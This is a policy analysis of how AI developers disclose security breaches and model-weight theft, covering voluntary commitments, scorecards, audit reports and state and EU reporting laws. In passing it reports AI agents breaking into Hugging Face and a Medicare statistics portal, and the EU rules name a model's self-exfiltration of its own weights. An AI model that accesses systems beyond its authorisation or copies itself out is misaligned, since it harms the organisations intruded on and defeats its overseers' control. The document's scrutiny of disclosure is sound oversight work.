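The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* were an early test of whether companies that make public security promises also publish evidence that they keep them. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to store unreleased weights securely, limit access to them and watch for insider threats, but did not promise to show anyone that they had done so.

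In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, three of them about model weights, and answered each for all 16 companies. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met that part of the commitment. Two of the researchers scored every case separately. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole group resolved the disagreements.

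The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points, Google and Amazon got one, and Meta got none.

The paper gives two poor averages for weight security, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. They differ because the software company Palantir is listed in the text among 11 companies with zero but has full marks in the tables. The 22.9% figure matches the tables, where ten companies have zero.

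Wang and colleagues found that outsiders had almost no way to tell whether a company had kept its promise, but these zeros don't show that the companies broke their promises. The researchers acknowledge that a company might have excellent controls and say nothing about them, and that only one of the eight commitments, on reporting the capabilities and risks of new models, included a promise to publish. By contrast, all 16 companies had described what their models could do, which they also do to sell them.

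They also found companies rating themselves generously. Salesforce, for instance, credited itself with encouraging outsiders to report flaws, but didn't say whether its reward programme covered its AI systems.

Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about how companies protect their model weights could weaken that protection. But for each of the three practices they asked about, at least one company had already published enough to receive credit. They take this as a sign that other companies could disclose more without harming themselves. They recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify, and suggest that they report on each one six months after making it. They praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but note that such a page doesn't prove that Anthropic has met them.

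### The newest scorecard

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, covers nine developers. Seven outside reviewers graded them on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. Five of the companies also answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

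None of the six categories is specifically about security. The closest is information sharing, in which Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. The other five got a D or D-. Grades for governance and accountability were mostly lower, from a B for Anthropic to an F for xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

In its evidence for the previous edition, from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded "No information found" under "serious incident reporting frameworks" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI has since published the governance framework and the procedure for misbehaving models described above, so its entry is out of date.

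The same evidence includes a long list of reports in which OpenAI describes criminals and state-backed groups who misused its models, and a shorter list of such reports from Anthropic. These reports are useful, and they show that both companies can write publicly about hostile and sometimes sophisticated actors without revealing too much. But catching a customer's misuse makes a company look vigilant, while reporting a break-in at its own offices makes it look careless, so a habit of publishing misuse reports is weak evidence that a company would also disclose its own breaches.

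| Developer | AI Lab Watch, preparation for extreme security (July 2025) | AI Lab Watch, sharing risk information (July 2025) | Wang and colleagues, weight security (end of 2024) | Future of Life Institute, information sharing (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3% | 35% | 67% | B+ |
| OpenAI | 0% | 32% | 67% | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 5% | 13% | 33% (Google) | B- |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 67% | Not graded |
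| Meta | 0% | 0% | 0% | D+ |
| xAI | 0% | 28% | Not scored | D |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | Not scored | D- |
| Mistral | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | D- |

Stein-Perlman gave Microsoft zero for security, while Wang and colleagues gave it 67%. These scores are compatible because Stein-Perlman assessed whether companies were preparing for the strongest attackers, and Wang and colleagues assessed whether they had described ordinary precautions. But readers can learn very little from either score about whether Microsoft could keep a model's weights secure. None of the three scorecards tests whether developers with better scores have fewer breaches.

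### What a silent year tells an outsider

If a developer announces no breaches for a year, how much that should reassure outsiders depends on how likely the developer was to notice a breach and how likely it was to disclose one it noticed. The following example uses invented numbers because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

Among 2,000 hypothetical developers, each with a 30% chance of a breach in a given year, we would expect 600 to have one. If each has a 50% chance of detecting its breach, 300 would find out. If only 20% of those tell the public, 60 would make an announcement and 1,940 would stay silent. Of the silent developers, 540 would have had a breach, which is about 28%. An outsider who started the year thinking the chance was 30% would therefore learn almost nothing from a developer's silence.

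Now suppose that the developers promise to disclose breaches, and that 95% of the breaches they detect become public. Then 285 developers announce a breach, and 315 of the 1,715 silent ones had one, or about 18%. Disclosing every detected breach would barely lower that share, because half of the developers with a breach don't know about it. If detection also rises to 90%, 513 developers announce a breach, and only 87 of the 1,487 silent ones had one, or about 6%.

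| | Developers disclose 20% of detected breaches | Developers disclose 95% of detected breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Developers detect 50% of breaches | 28% | 18% |
| Developers detect 90% of breaches | 26% | 6% |

*Chance that a developer had a breach, given that it announced none (illustrative).*

If *b* is the chance of a breach, *d* the chance of detecting it and *s* the chance of disclosing a detected breach, the chance that a developer that discloses no breach has had one is *b*(1 − *ds*) / (1 − *bds*). This depends on detection and disclosure only through their product, so when one is low, raising the other has little effect. Better detection alone helps the company but lowers the figure only from 28% to 26%, because the company still keeps most of what it finds to itself.

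A promise to disclose breaches and a published audit report are more useful together, because a developer can disclose only the breaches it detects, and the report can give evidence of whether it would detect them. An accountant's Type 2 report can describe tests of the controls that log and flag unusual access, and a penetration tester can record whether the company's staff noticed the attack. Both help only if they cover the systems that hold the model weights, not just the products that customers buy.

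The example leaves out that the thief or a journalist can also reveal a breach, which would make silence a little more reassuring. Detection can also take much longer than a year. Schneier discusses F5, a maker of networking software, which disclosed in 2025 that hackers working for a government had been inside its network for a long time. By 2028, silence about breaches in 2025 may therefore be stronger evidence that none occurred than it is now.

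The outsider also has to guess how much a promise raises the chance of disclosure. A promise probably helps somewhat, because an employee who wants to disclose a breach can point to it, and a company that hides a breach risks being accused of deceiving its customers or investors. It would help more if an executive had to sign a statement each year saying the company knew of no undisclosed breach. Hiding a known breach would then require the executive to sign a false statement, whereas otherwise the company can stay quiet by putting off a decision.

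### Whether a promise punishes honest developers

One objection is that developers who look hard for breaches and report them honestly will seem worse than those who do neither. On the numbers above, a developer that detects 90% of breaches and discloses 95% of those would announce one in about a quarter of all years, while a developer that detects half and discloses a fifth of those would announce one in 3% of years. Both have breaches equally often, but the better-run developer would announce them eight or nine times as often.

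A developer could also keep its promise to disclose breaches while hardly looking for them. If it detected only 10% of its breaches, it would announce one in about 3% of years, much like the secretive company. The public would learn equally little from its silence, but the developer could still claim to be committed to openness.

Disclosure can depend on whether a developer looks for incidents, as Anthropic's conduct in July 2026 shows. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit by Same Evaluation*, describes how the company suspended some evaluations of its models, reviewed past ones, and four days later began contacting affected organizations, which had not known anything was wrong. No law required the review, Mercer notes, and a developer that had skipped it would have had nothing to disclose. These were model-caused incidents rather than breaches of Anthropic,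 but developers have the same incentive not to look for breaches.

Common rules would remove part of the penalty for disclosing. If every developer had to disclose the same kinds of event, an announcement would no longer single out the developer that chose to be candid, and readers could compare companies. Such rules are still patchy. The Institute for Law & AI thought the law might not have required OpenAI to disclose even its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Developers could agree on rules among themselves, though those with the most to hide would have the least reason to join. A duty to disclose findings doesn't oblige developers to look for problems, so the rules would also have to set minimum standards for monitoring and record-keeping.

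Independent detection deals more directly with companies that don't look for security problems. A company gains less by not looking if auditors, hired testers or members of the public are likely to find the problem anyway, and it does better to find it first. There was little of this scrutiny at the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues gave eight of their 16 companies zero for encouraging outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. Outside testers are also better at finding vulnerabilities than at detecting past breaches, so an assessor meant to catch undisclosed breaches would need access to the developer's logs and incident records.

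Advocates can also give credit for self-reporting. In American aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, which makes reporting the safer choice. Customers, insurers and regulators could similarly be more lenient about a breach that an AI developer finds and announces itself than about one that it conceals. Scorecard compilers could award points for prompt and detailed notice. The public is harder to persuade, because headlines about a theft rarely mention that the company's monitoring worked. An audit report that was already public would help here too, since readers could check whether the company had been unusually good at looking for breaches.

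## The case for confidential disclosure

People who favour confidential disclosure argue that information about a breach should go to those who can act on it. A customer whose access keys were stolen from a developer can cancel the keys. If the thieves got in through a supplier, another developer that uses the same supplier can check its own logs. A member of the public can do neither. On this view, a developer should tell the people affected by the breach, customers under a confidentiality agreement, and other developers.

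Readers of confidential reports can learn much more than the public would. If every report had to be fit for publication, companies might write less in all of them.

### Trust centres and restricted reports

A company checks who is asking for a restricted report before releasing it through its trust centre. *Why You Can't Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report*, by the American audit firm Sensiba, mentions such checks for the reports on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

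The restricted-use clause in a SOC 2 report names the report's intended readers, but it doesn't bind a stranger who finds the report online. A company that wants to keep the report secret therefore still needs a confidentiality agreement.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers can tell each other about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given by the forum's director, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are not members.

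In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and poisoned training data;
- threats of unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them, including who the attackers are, how they attack and what technical traces they leave;
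- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

A developer that caught someone trying to steal its weights could therefore share the attacker's methods under the agreement. The agreement less obviously covers the theft of customer records, because it is about threats to models. The Forum also hasn't described any duty to report a breach or any deadline for doing so.

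Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), these include detecting intruders better, preparing for incidents and repairing their own systems. The limits matter because a warning about an attack may reveal how a rival builds its models.

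Members of the Frontier Model Forum keep the content of what they share secret. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, but it gives no numbers and describes no particular case. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had said that the details of how members implement and use their information-sharing agreement were unclear. Outsiders still can't tell whether any member has told the others about a break-in.

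The press has reported one use of the channel. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect Chinese competitors who copy their models through distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. All three companies stand to gain commercially from this work, whereas a developer whose weights had just been stolen would have much less to gain from telling its rivals.

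Private sharing can coexist with public disclosure. In the White House scorecard, Wang and colleagues found that the Forum's six members were the six companies that scored highest for public evidence that they had kept their promises. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the members, because companies could earn points for taking part in a forum of this kind.

### Readers could misunderstand the findings

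Accounting rules reflect the concern that readers without the right background will misread detailed test results. The audit firm Linford & Co explains that a SOC 3 report leaves out the detailed tests because its readers either don't need a SOC 2 report or don't know enough to use one well. Suppose an accountant samples 25 departing employees and finds that the company closed one of their accounts two days late. A security manager would ask whether anyone used the account in those two days, but a headline writer might report only that the company failed an audit.

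The public reaction to two audits of a WhatsApp service is a real example. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. Its Private Processing system lets an AI model on Meta's servers summarize those messages inside specially protected hardware meant to keep out even Meta's engineers. Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine the system in 2025. Trail of Bits' report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025), lists 28 findings, and NCC Group's report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025), lists 21.

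heise online's *WhatsApp's AI writing help promises maximum data protection* added together the findings of the two audits, reported 49 vulnerabilities and concluded that the system was "anything but secure at the time of the audits". But 12 of the 28 Trail of Bits findings were rated "informational", the lowest rating. The sum also seems to count some flaws twice. For example, both teams noticed that Meta itself supplied encryption keys to users' phones, which could have let it single out particular users.

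Even the ratings are hard to compare. Both teams appear to have found that the system would keep accepting old software indefinitely, but Bakos Lang and colleagues rated this a medium risk, while Hess and colleagues rated it informational.

So a specialist publication can overcount, and ordinary readers would probably do worse. This is a good reason to explain findings but a weaker one to hide them. heise correctly reported that the auditors had found serious problems, and made clear that it was describing the system at the time of the audits. Anyone who doubted the total of 49 could check it against both reports.

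### Companies could commission gentler tests

A company that expects the public to read a test report may order an easier test. It could exclude its oldest systems, withhold source code from the testers, or give them a week to do a month's work. It could also commission a thorough test in private, fix the flaws the testers find, then publish the flattering result of a second test.

The case for confidential disclosure is plausible because the most useful tests are the ones most likely to embarrass the company that pays for them. Nobody prominent seems to have made this argument in print about AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest when it warns that companies share less if they fear penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

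Even a company that shows its audit only to customers wants it to look good. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of software vendors that help companies prepare for SOC examinations, some of which promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. The vendors found a market for speed even though few people besides a company's customers and partners read its SOC 2 reports.

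Publication also makes some lenient tests easier to spot, since readers can see that the testers had only a week or never touched the systems that hold the model weights. A private rehearsal before the published test is harder to spot. It gives outsiders too favorable a picture, but the company has at least found and fixed the weaknesses.

If a developer promised to publish every penetration test, its security team might hesitate to order a harsh one. The developer could instead promise to publish one test a year, with a minimum scope announced in advance, and keep the rest private.

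### Early statements could do harm

In the first days after a break-in, investigators may not know how the intruder got in, what they copied, or whether they still have access. Announcing the breach then could prompt the intruder to delete evidence or hide better. The announcement could also be wrong. If a company says its model weights are safe and later discovers a copy elsewhere, it has misled customers and investors, who may sue.

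The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines for reporting to governments produce "premature and unreliable reports" if they assume that a company has already found the root cause. The risk is greater with public statements because they are harder to correct than a report to a regulator, which a company can fix with a phone call. Meserole also told a congressional subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on when information they volunteer to government agencies could become public.

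This is mostly an objection to publishing details too soon. The company could first publish a short notice that someone had broken in, without guessing at the cause. Sometimes even that would alert an intruder who is still inside. A delay is then reasonable, but only until the company has shut the intruder out.

Fear of lawsuits is a less sympathetic reason for silence, because liability exists partly to compensate people whom a company has harmed. The Forum may still be right, but it represents companies that would be the defendants.

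The Forum also advises against rules that would require companies to report to regulators because they took part in private sharing. This protection would probably help companies speak more freely to each other, but five competitors could then learn of a break-in before any public authority did.

### What a test report gives an attacker

The most familiar argument for confidentiality is that details help attackers. Sensiba gives this as a reason not to publish even SOC 2 reports, which competitors and "people with nefarious intentions" could read. The argument is stronger for full penetration-test reports, which may contain instructions for breaking in, though most parts of such a report do not.

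| Part of the report | What an attacker gains | What an outside judge gains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A hint about which systems nobody tested | Whether the test covered the weights or only a product |
| Method | Little, if the description is general | How hard the testers tried, and how much help they had |
| Dates and effort | Some idea of how old the results are | Whether the results are still relevant, and whether the testers had enough time |
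| Count of findings by severity | Almost nothing | A rough idea of how many serious problems the testers found |
| Technical details | A possible way in, if the weakness is still open | A chance for experts to check the testers' reasoning |
| Fix status | A list of what is still open | Whether the company acts on bad news |

The scope is probably the most valuable part of a security test report for an outside judge. A reader who knows only that testers found no critical weaknesses can't tell whether they attacked the developer's training systems or its marketing website. Attackers gain less from knowing the scope, because anyone capable of stealing model weights can usually guess which systems matter.

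The number of findings is safe to publish but easy to overrate. A thorough test of a good system may find more flaws than a cursory test of a bad one, and the two WhatsApp teams disagreed about how serious one flaw was. To interpret the number, readers need to know how thorough the test was and what rating scale it used.

Disclosing whether a flaw has been fixed is difficult because that information is most useful to both attackers and people assessing the company's security while the flaw is still open. Technical details are the main danger, and a company can remove them while publishing the rest.

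### The published WhatsApp reports

Meta made nearly all of this public. The 118-page Trail of Bits report became public at Meta's request. NCC Group published its report at about the same time, with "Client Confidential" still in the page footers.

| | Hess and colleagues (Trail of Bits) | Bakos Lang and colleagues (NCC Group) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks | 115 person-days |
| Findings | 28 | 21 |
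| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | None listed |
| Still open | 8 | 5, of which Meta accepted the risk of 4 |
| Left out | Physical attacks; outside suppliers' software | Outside suppliers' services; software dependencies |

These tests were rigorous. Hess and colleagues had full access to the source code and documentation, and they treated Meta's own staff as possible attackers, including people who could physically reach the servers. Eight of their findings were high severity. By the time the report came out, Meta had fully fixed six of these and partly fixed the other two. We don't know whether Meta had decided to publish before it chose the scope, so this only partly addresses the worry about gentler tests.

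Readers can catch things in the full text that they would miss in a summary. Hess and colleagues say in their executive summary that Meta had resolved three flaws that made it harder for researchers to track the software on its servers. In the appendix on fixes, they list one of them as unresolved and print Meta's reasons for leaving it. The flaw is low-severity and the discrepancy is probably a slip, but someone who read only the summary would have believed that Meta had fixed it.

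Meta held some things back. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that outside researchers can inspect the AI model and its standing instructions only under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders also can't rebuild all of the server software from public code to check that it matches what Meta runs. The testers identify many repairs only by internal code change numbers, which mean nothing to anyone outside Meta. Readers can see exactly what the testers claim about the repairs but have to trust them that the repairs work.

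WhatsApp had published a security test before. *WhatsApp End-to-End Encrypted Backups Security Assessment* (Fernick, 2021) describes a 35-day review by three NCC Group consultants, after which the firm retested its findings and prepared a public report. The order was similar in 2025. Hess and colleagues finished testing in February, checked the fixes in April and May, and delivered the final report in August. This gave Meta almost six months to repair the system before the public could read about its flaws.

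### What a useful redaction keeps

A high-severity flaw in WhatsApp's Private Inference system shows how little a published report needs to redact. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that phones checked a fingerprint of the server's software before sending the server any messages. But the server loaded some settings after the fingerprint was taken. A malicious insider could have added a setting that made the server run extra code, perhaps to copy every message, and the phones' check would not have detected it. Meta fixed this by restricting which settings the server accepts.

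If Meta had needed to publish before the repair, it could have said that an insider who controlled the host machine might run unauthorized code without alerting users, that the testers rated the flaw high severity, and that it expected to fix it by a given month. Outsiders would have known who could exploit the flaw, what would happen and whether Meta was dealing with it, but an attacker would still have had to find the settings.

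For a test of the systems that protect model weights, a useful redacted report would keep:

- the kinds of system that the testers attacked, and those they left out;
- the access they started with, such as an ordinary employee's account, and the time they had;
- the number of findings at each level of severity, with the scale explained;
- whether they reached a copy of the weights, and whether the developer's staff noticed;
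- what remains open among the serious findings, in general terms;
- the testers' own statement of whether the cuts change the overall picture.

The developer could remove network addresses, account names, software versions and the exact steps of each attack from the report. The redacted version would still contain far more than a typical summary letter. The developer would also need the testing firm's permission, since the reports by Hess and colleagues and by Bakos Lang and colleagues both carry notices that forbid copying without the firm's consent.

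### Fixed and unfixed weaknesses

No evidence has turned up that anyone used either WhatsApp report to attack the service. Trail of Bits wrote about the subject again in April 2026, more than seven months after the report came out, and mentioned no such attack. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a successful attack might go unnoticed, and a company is more likely to publish a report when it expects no trouble from it. Meta also had an unusual reason to publish: it was asking users to believe that it couldn't read their messages. That reason doesn't apply to the systems that protect a developer's model weights, because the public isn't asked to use them.

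The argument about attackers holds up well for unfixed weaknesses, though with exceptions. The eight findings that Hess and colleagues listed as open were all of low or informational severity. Meta had only partly fixed two serious findings, one of which was that the system couldn't fully prove that its protected processors belonged to Meta. To exploit this, an attacker would probably have had to physically extract secret keys from a processor. Meta could reasonably publish a weakness that was so hard to exploit, but publishing one that an attacker could exploit remotely would have been reckless.

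Publishing the details of a weakness after a company has fixed it may still help people attack other companies, though it does much less to help them attack that one. Trail of Bits warns that other systems built on the same kind of protected hardware are likely to have similar flaws. In such cases, the developer should warn the operators of those systems privately and give them time to make repairs before publishing. The Frontier Model Forum could pass the warning to its members, but someone would have to contact xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek separately.

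A company can repair a line of code in an afternoon, but it may keep the same network layout for years, so a description of the route to the model weights could help attackers long after the company has fixed a particular weakness. A developer can remove those details and publish the rest. If it still withholds a two-year-old report on weaknesses it has repaired, it is probably less worried about attackers than about bad press, lawsuits or making future testers less candid.

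## The case for reporting to governments under legal deadlines

A law can bind all developers, whereas a promise to publish breaches binds only the developer that makes it, and an information-sharing agreement binds only the companies that sign it. People who favour a legal duty want developers to report serious breaches to a public authority by a fixed deadline. The authority can keep technical details secret, so a developer can describe how the intruder got in and which weaknesses it hasn't yet repaired. The authority can also compare reports from different companies, and take a developer to court for lying or failing to report.

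California's legislators concluded in SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, that reporting had to be mandatory because "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They also exempted the reports from public-records requests because publication could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

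A duty to report confidentially would also spare honest developers bad publicity. But these benefits depend on the law covering the right events, and American state laws on frontier AI mostly leave out the theft of model weights.

### Singapore's demand and OpenAI's answer

On 13 October 2026 K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened. OpenAI had not told Australia until September that one of its agents had got into a Medicare statistics portal in June. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied to Shanmugam two days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*.

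Lehane backed reporting rules set by legislation or regulation, and eventually international standards. He proposed no deadline himself. He thought governments should set their own, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would "put an actual timeline on that". For now, he said, the company contacts an affected organization immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". The condition weakens this promise, because a company can take as long as it likes to become confident.

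He had a decent reason for leaving the choice to governments. He said some want a deep analysis before they hear anything, and others "just want to know as soon as we know". A law can satisfy both by requiring a short early notice and a fuller report later, which is roughly what the EU has done.

A model caused the incident behind Singapore's demand, and a rule written with that in mind might not cover the theft of a developer's weights. Australia's government was also working on formal reporting protocols in October, with recommendations from OpenAI. OpenAI knows better than most officials what it can find out about an incident in a day or a week, but it has an interest in lenient deadlines.

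### The European deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets deadlines in days, and developers may sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules, and Meta declined to sign.

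Under Commitment 9 of that chapter, a developer that learns of its model's involvement in an incident must send a first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", which means that someone, or the model itself, has copied the weights out of the company;
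- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where applicable. A developer has to report a stolen model sooner than a death, perhaps because the authorities may still be able to limit the damage from the theft.

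A developer must report once it reasonably suspects that its model was involved in an incident. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, and the developer's response, and notes anything still unknown. The root cause analysis can come later, which largely answers the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that early deadlines force companies to guess at causes. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

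The deadlines probably apply when an intruder steals a model's weights, since the Code explicitly names "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, and the brackets would be unnecessary if only escapes by the model counted. But a developer could argue otherwise on two grounds. The deadlines apply if the "involvement of their model" led to the breach, and a model does nothing when an intruder copies its weights with a stolen password. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also lists death, damage to health, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, and harm to property or the environment, but not theft of weights. The question is important enough that the AI Office should settle it in writing.

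The Commission's powers to enforce these parts of the Act began in August 2026, and the EU requested security information that same month. The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand information matters as much as the fines, because an authority that only receives reports will never hear from a developer that decides not to send one.

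The fines are for violating the Act, not the Code. If a developer reported a theft on the ninth day, the Commission would still have to show that this was an undue delay. A developer that had signed up to the Code's five-day deadline would find it awkward to deny this, whereas Meta could say that it had never accepted that deadline.

Little of this reaches the public. Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report like OpenAI's, and any updates, with redactions only where national security law requires them. They publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A summary gives a high-level description of the risk assessment results and security measures, so a developer could revise it after a theft without mentioning the theft.

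Some misbehaviour by models also falls outside the Code. The Next Web points out that an abandoned wiki full of posts by OpenAI's agents doesn't fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories, because nobody suffered a security breach or measurable harm.

### Three American states

California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company that makes a capable model with less computation does not have to report such incidents.

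Stealing weights, tampering with them or accessing them without authorization counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The bill was stricter in July 2025, when it covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, and any theft of them, whether or not anyone was hurt, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators had added the condition about death or injury by September, according to a later analysis by the same committee. The findings in the final act don't include a reason for the change.

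Legislators made the duty to report depend on an injury that may come months after the breach, or that nobody ever traces to the stolen model. They may have worried that "unauthorized access" could include an engineer opening the wrong folder, and that an office receiving a report of every such slip might miss the serious ones. But they could have prevented this by requiring reports only when someone copied or altered the weights.

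New York also narrowed its law. The New York State Senate's original bill covered theft, unauthorized access and "inadvertent release" of weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same injury condition as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

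New York sets a shorter deadline than California. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The second trigger is useful because a company can't delay the deadline by avoiding a formal conclusion. Reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, and large developers are charged for the office's running costs.

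Illinois followed in July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The definition of such an incident, including the injury condition, is the same.

All three states exempt incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. Each will instead produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The officials who write it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. These yearly reports go to legislators and the governor. The laws don't expressly require publication, though such reports are normally public.

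The state penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois has the same limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the maximum fine under the AI Act would be about $600 million. In California and New York, the fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these laws set no fine if they don't.

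A company may still prefer to pay for a lawyer's advice and report a death rather than have an attorney general publicly accuse it of hiding one. But a possible $1 million fine gives a developer little financial reason to admit a theft, even where the law applies.

Another provision of California's law, which could matter more, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knew someone had copied its weights could therefore break the law by telling the public the weights were safe, even if nobody had been hurt, though it could lawfully say nothing.

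The law also protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents if they report to the attorney general or a federal authority, but not if they tell a journalist. They must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A theft of dangerous weights might meet that test.

### Independent audits in Illinois

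The duties above rely on developers to report on themselves. The law firm Akerman argues that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks but so far have no clear way to verify that developers follow them. Illinois adds a means of verification by requiring frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and it is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

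The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with revenue above $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes.

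Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. The report must describe what the auditor reviewed and how, any material failures to comply, and the developer's internal controls. The developer must also describe its redactions and give the reasons for them, as far as it safely can. Of the laws discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring the redacted audit reports that advocates of publication want.

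Readers may still learn less about security from the audit than they hope. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework, which must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. A developer that promises little will find it easier to comply. The auditor also doesn't have to check directly whether the developer reported every incident it should have, because the reporting duty is in a different section of the act. The framework must, however, describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

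The developer sends the emergency agency and the attorney general the redacted report, and when they ask for access, the act also lets it redact what it provides. Legislators seem to have expected officials to hold some unredacted copies, since the act exempts these from public-records requests, but they gave officials no clear right to demand one. The authorities could therefore end up with the same document as everyone else, which would undercut one of the main reasons for reporting to governments.

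New York and California both considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of New York's act that would have required a yearly audit with a published, redacted summary report. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final act has no such requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly audits from 2030, to give the young industry of AI auditors time to grow, but the proposal did not become law.

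Two other Californian bills deal with who checks AI systems. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors. Either bill could make audits more credible, but neither 2025 version would have required developers to report a breach.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that signed it could dismiss an auditor whose findings it disliked and face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

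### Rules on listed companies and personal data

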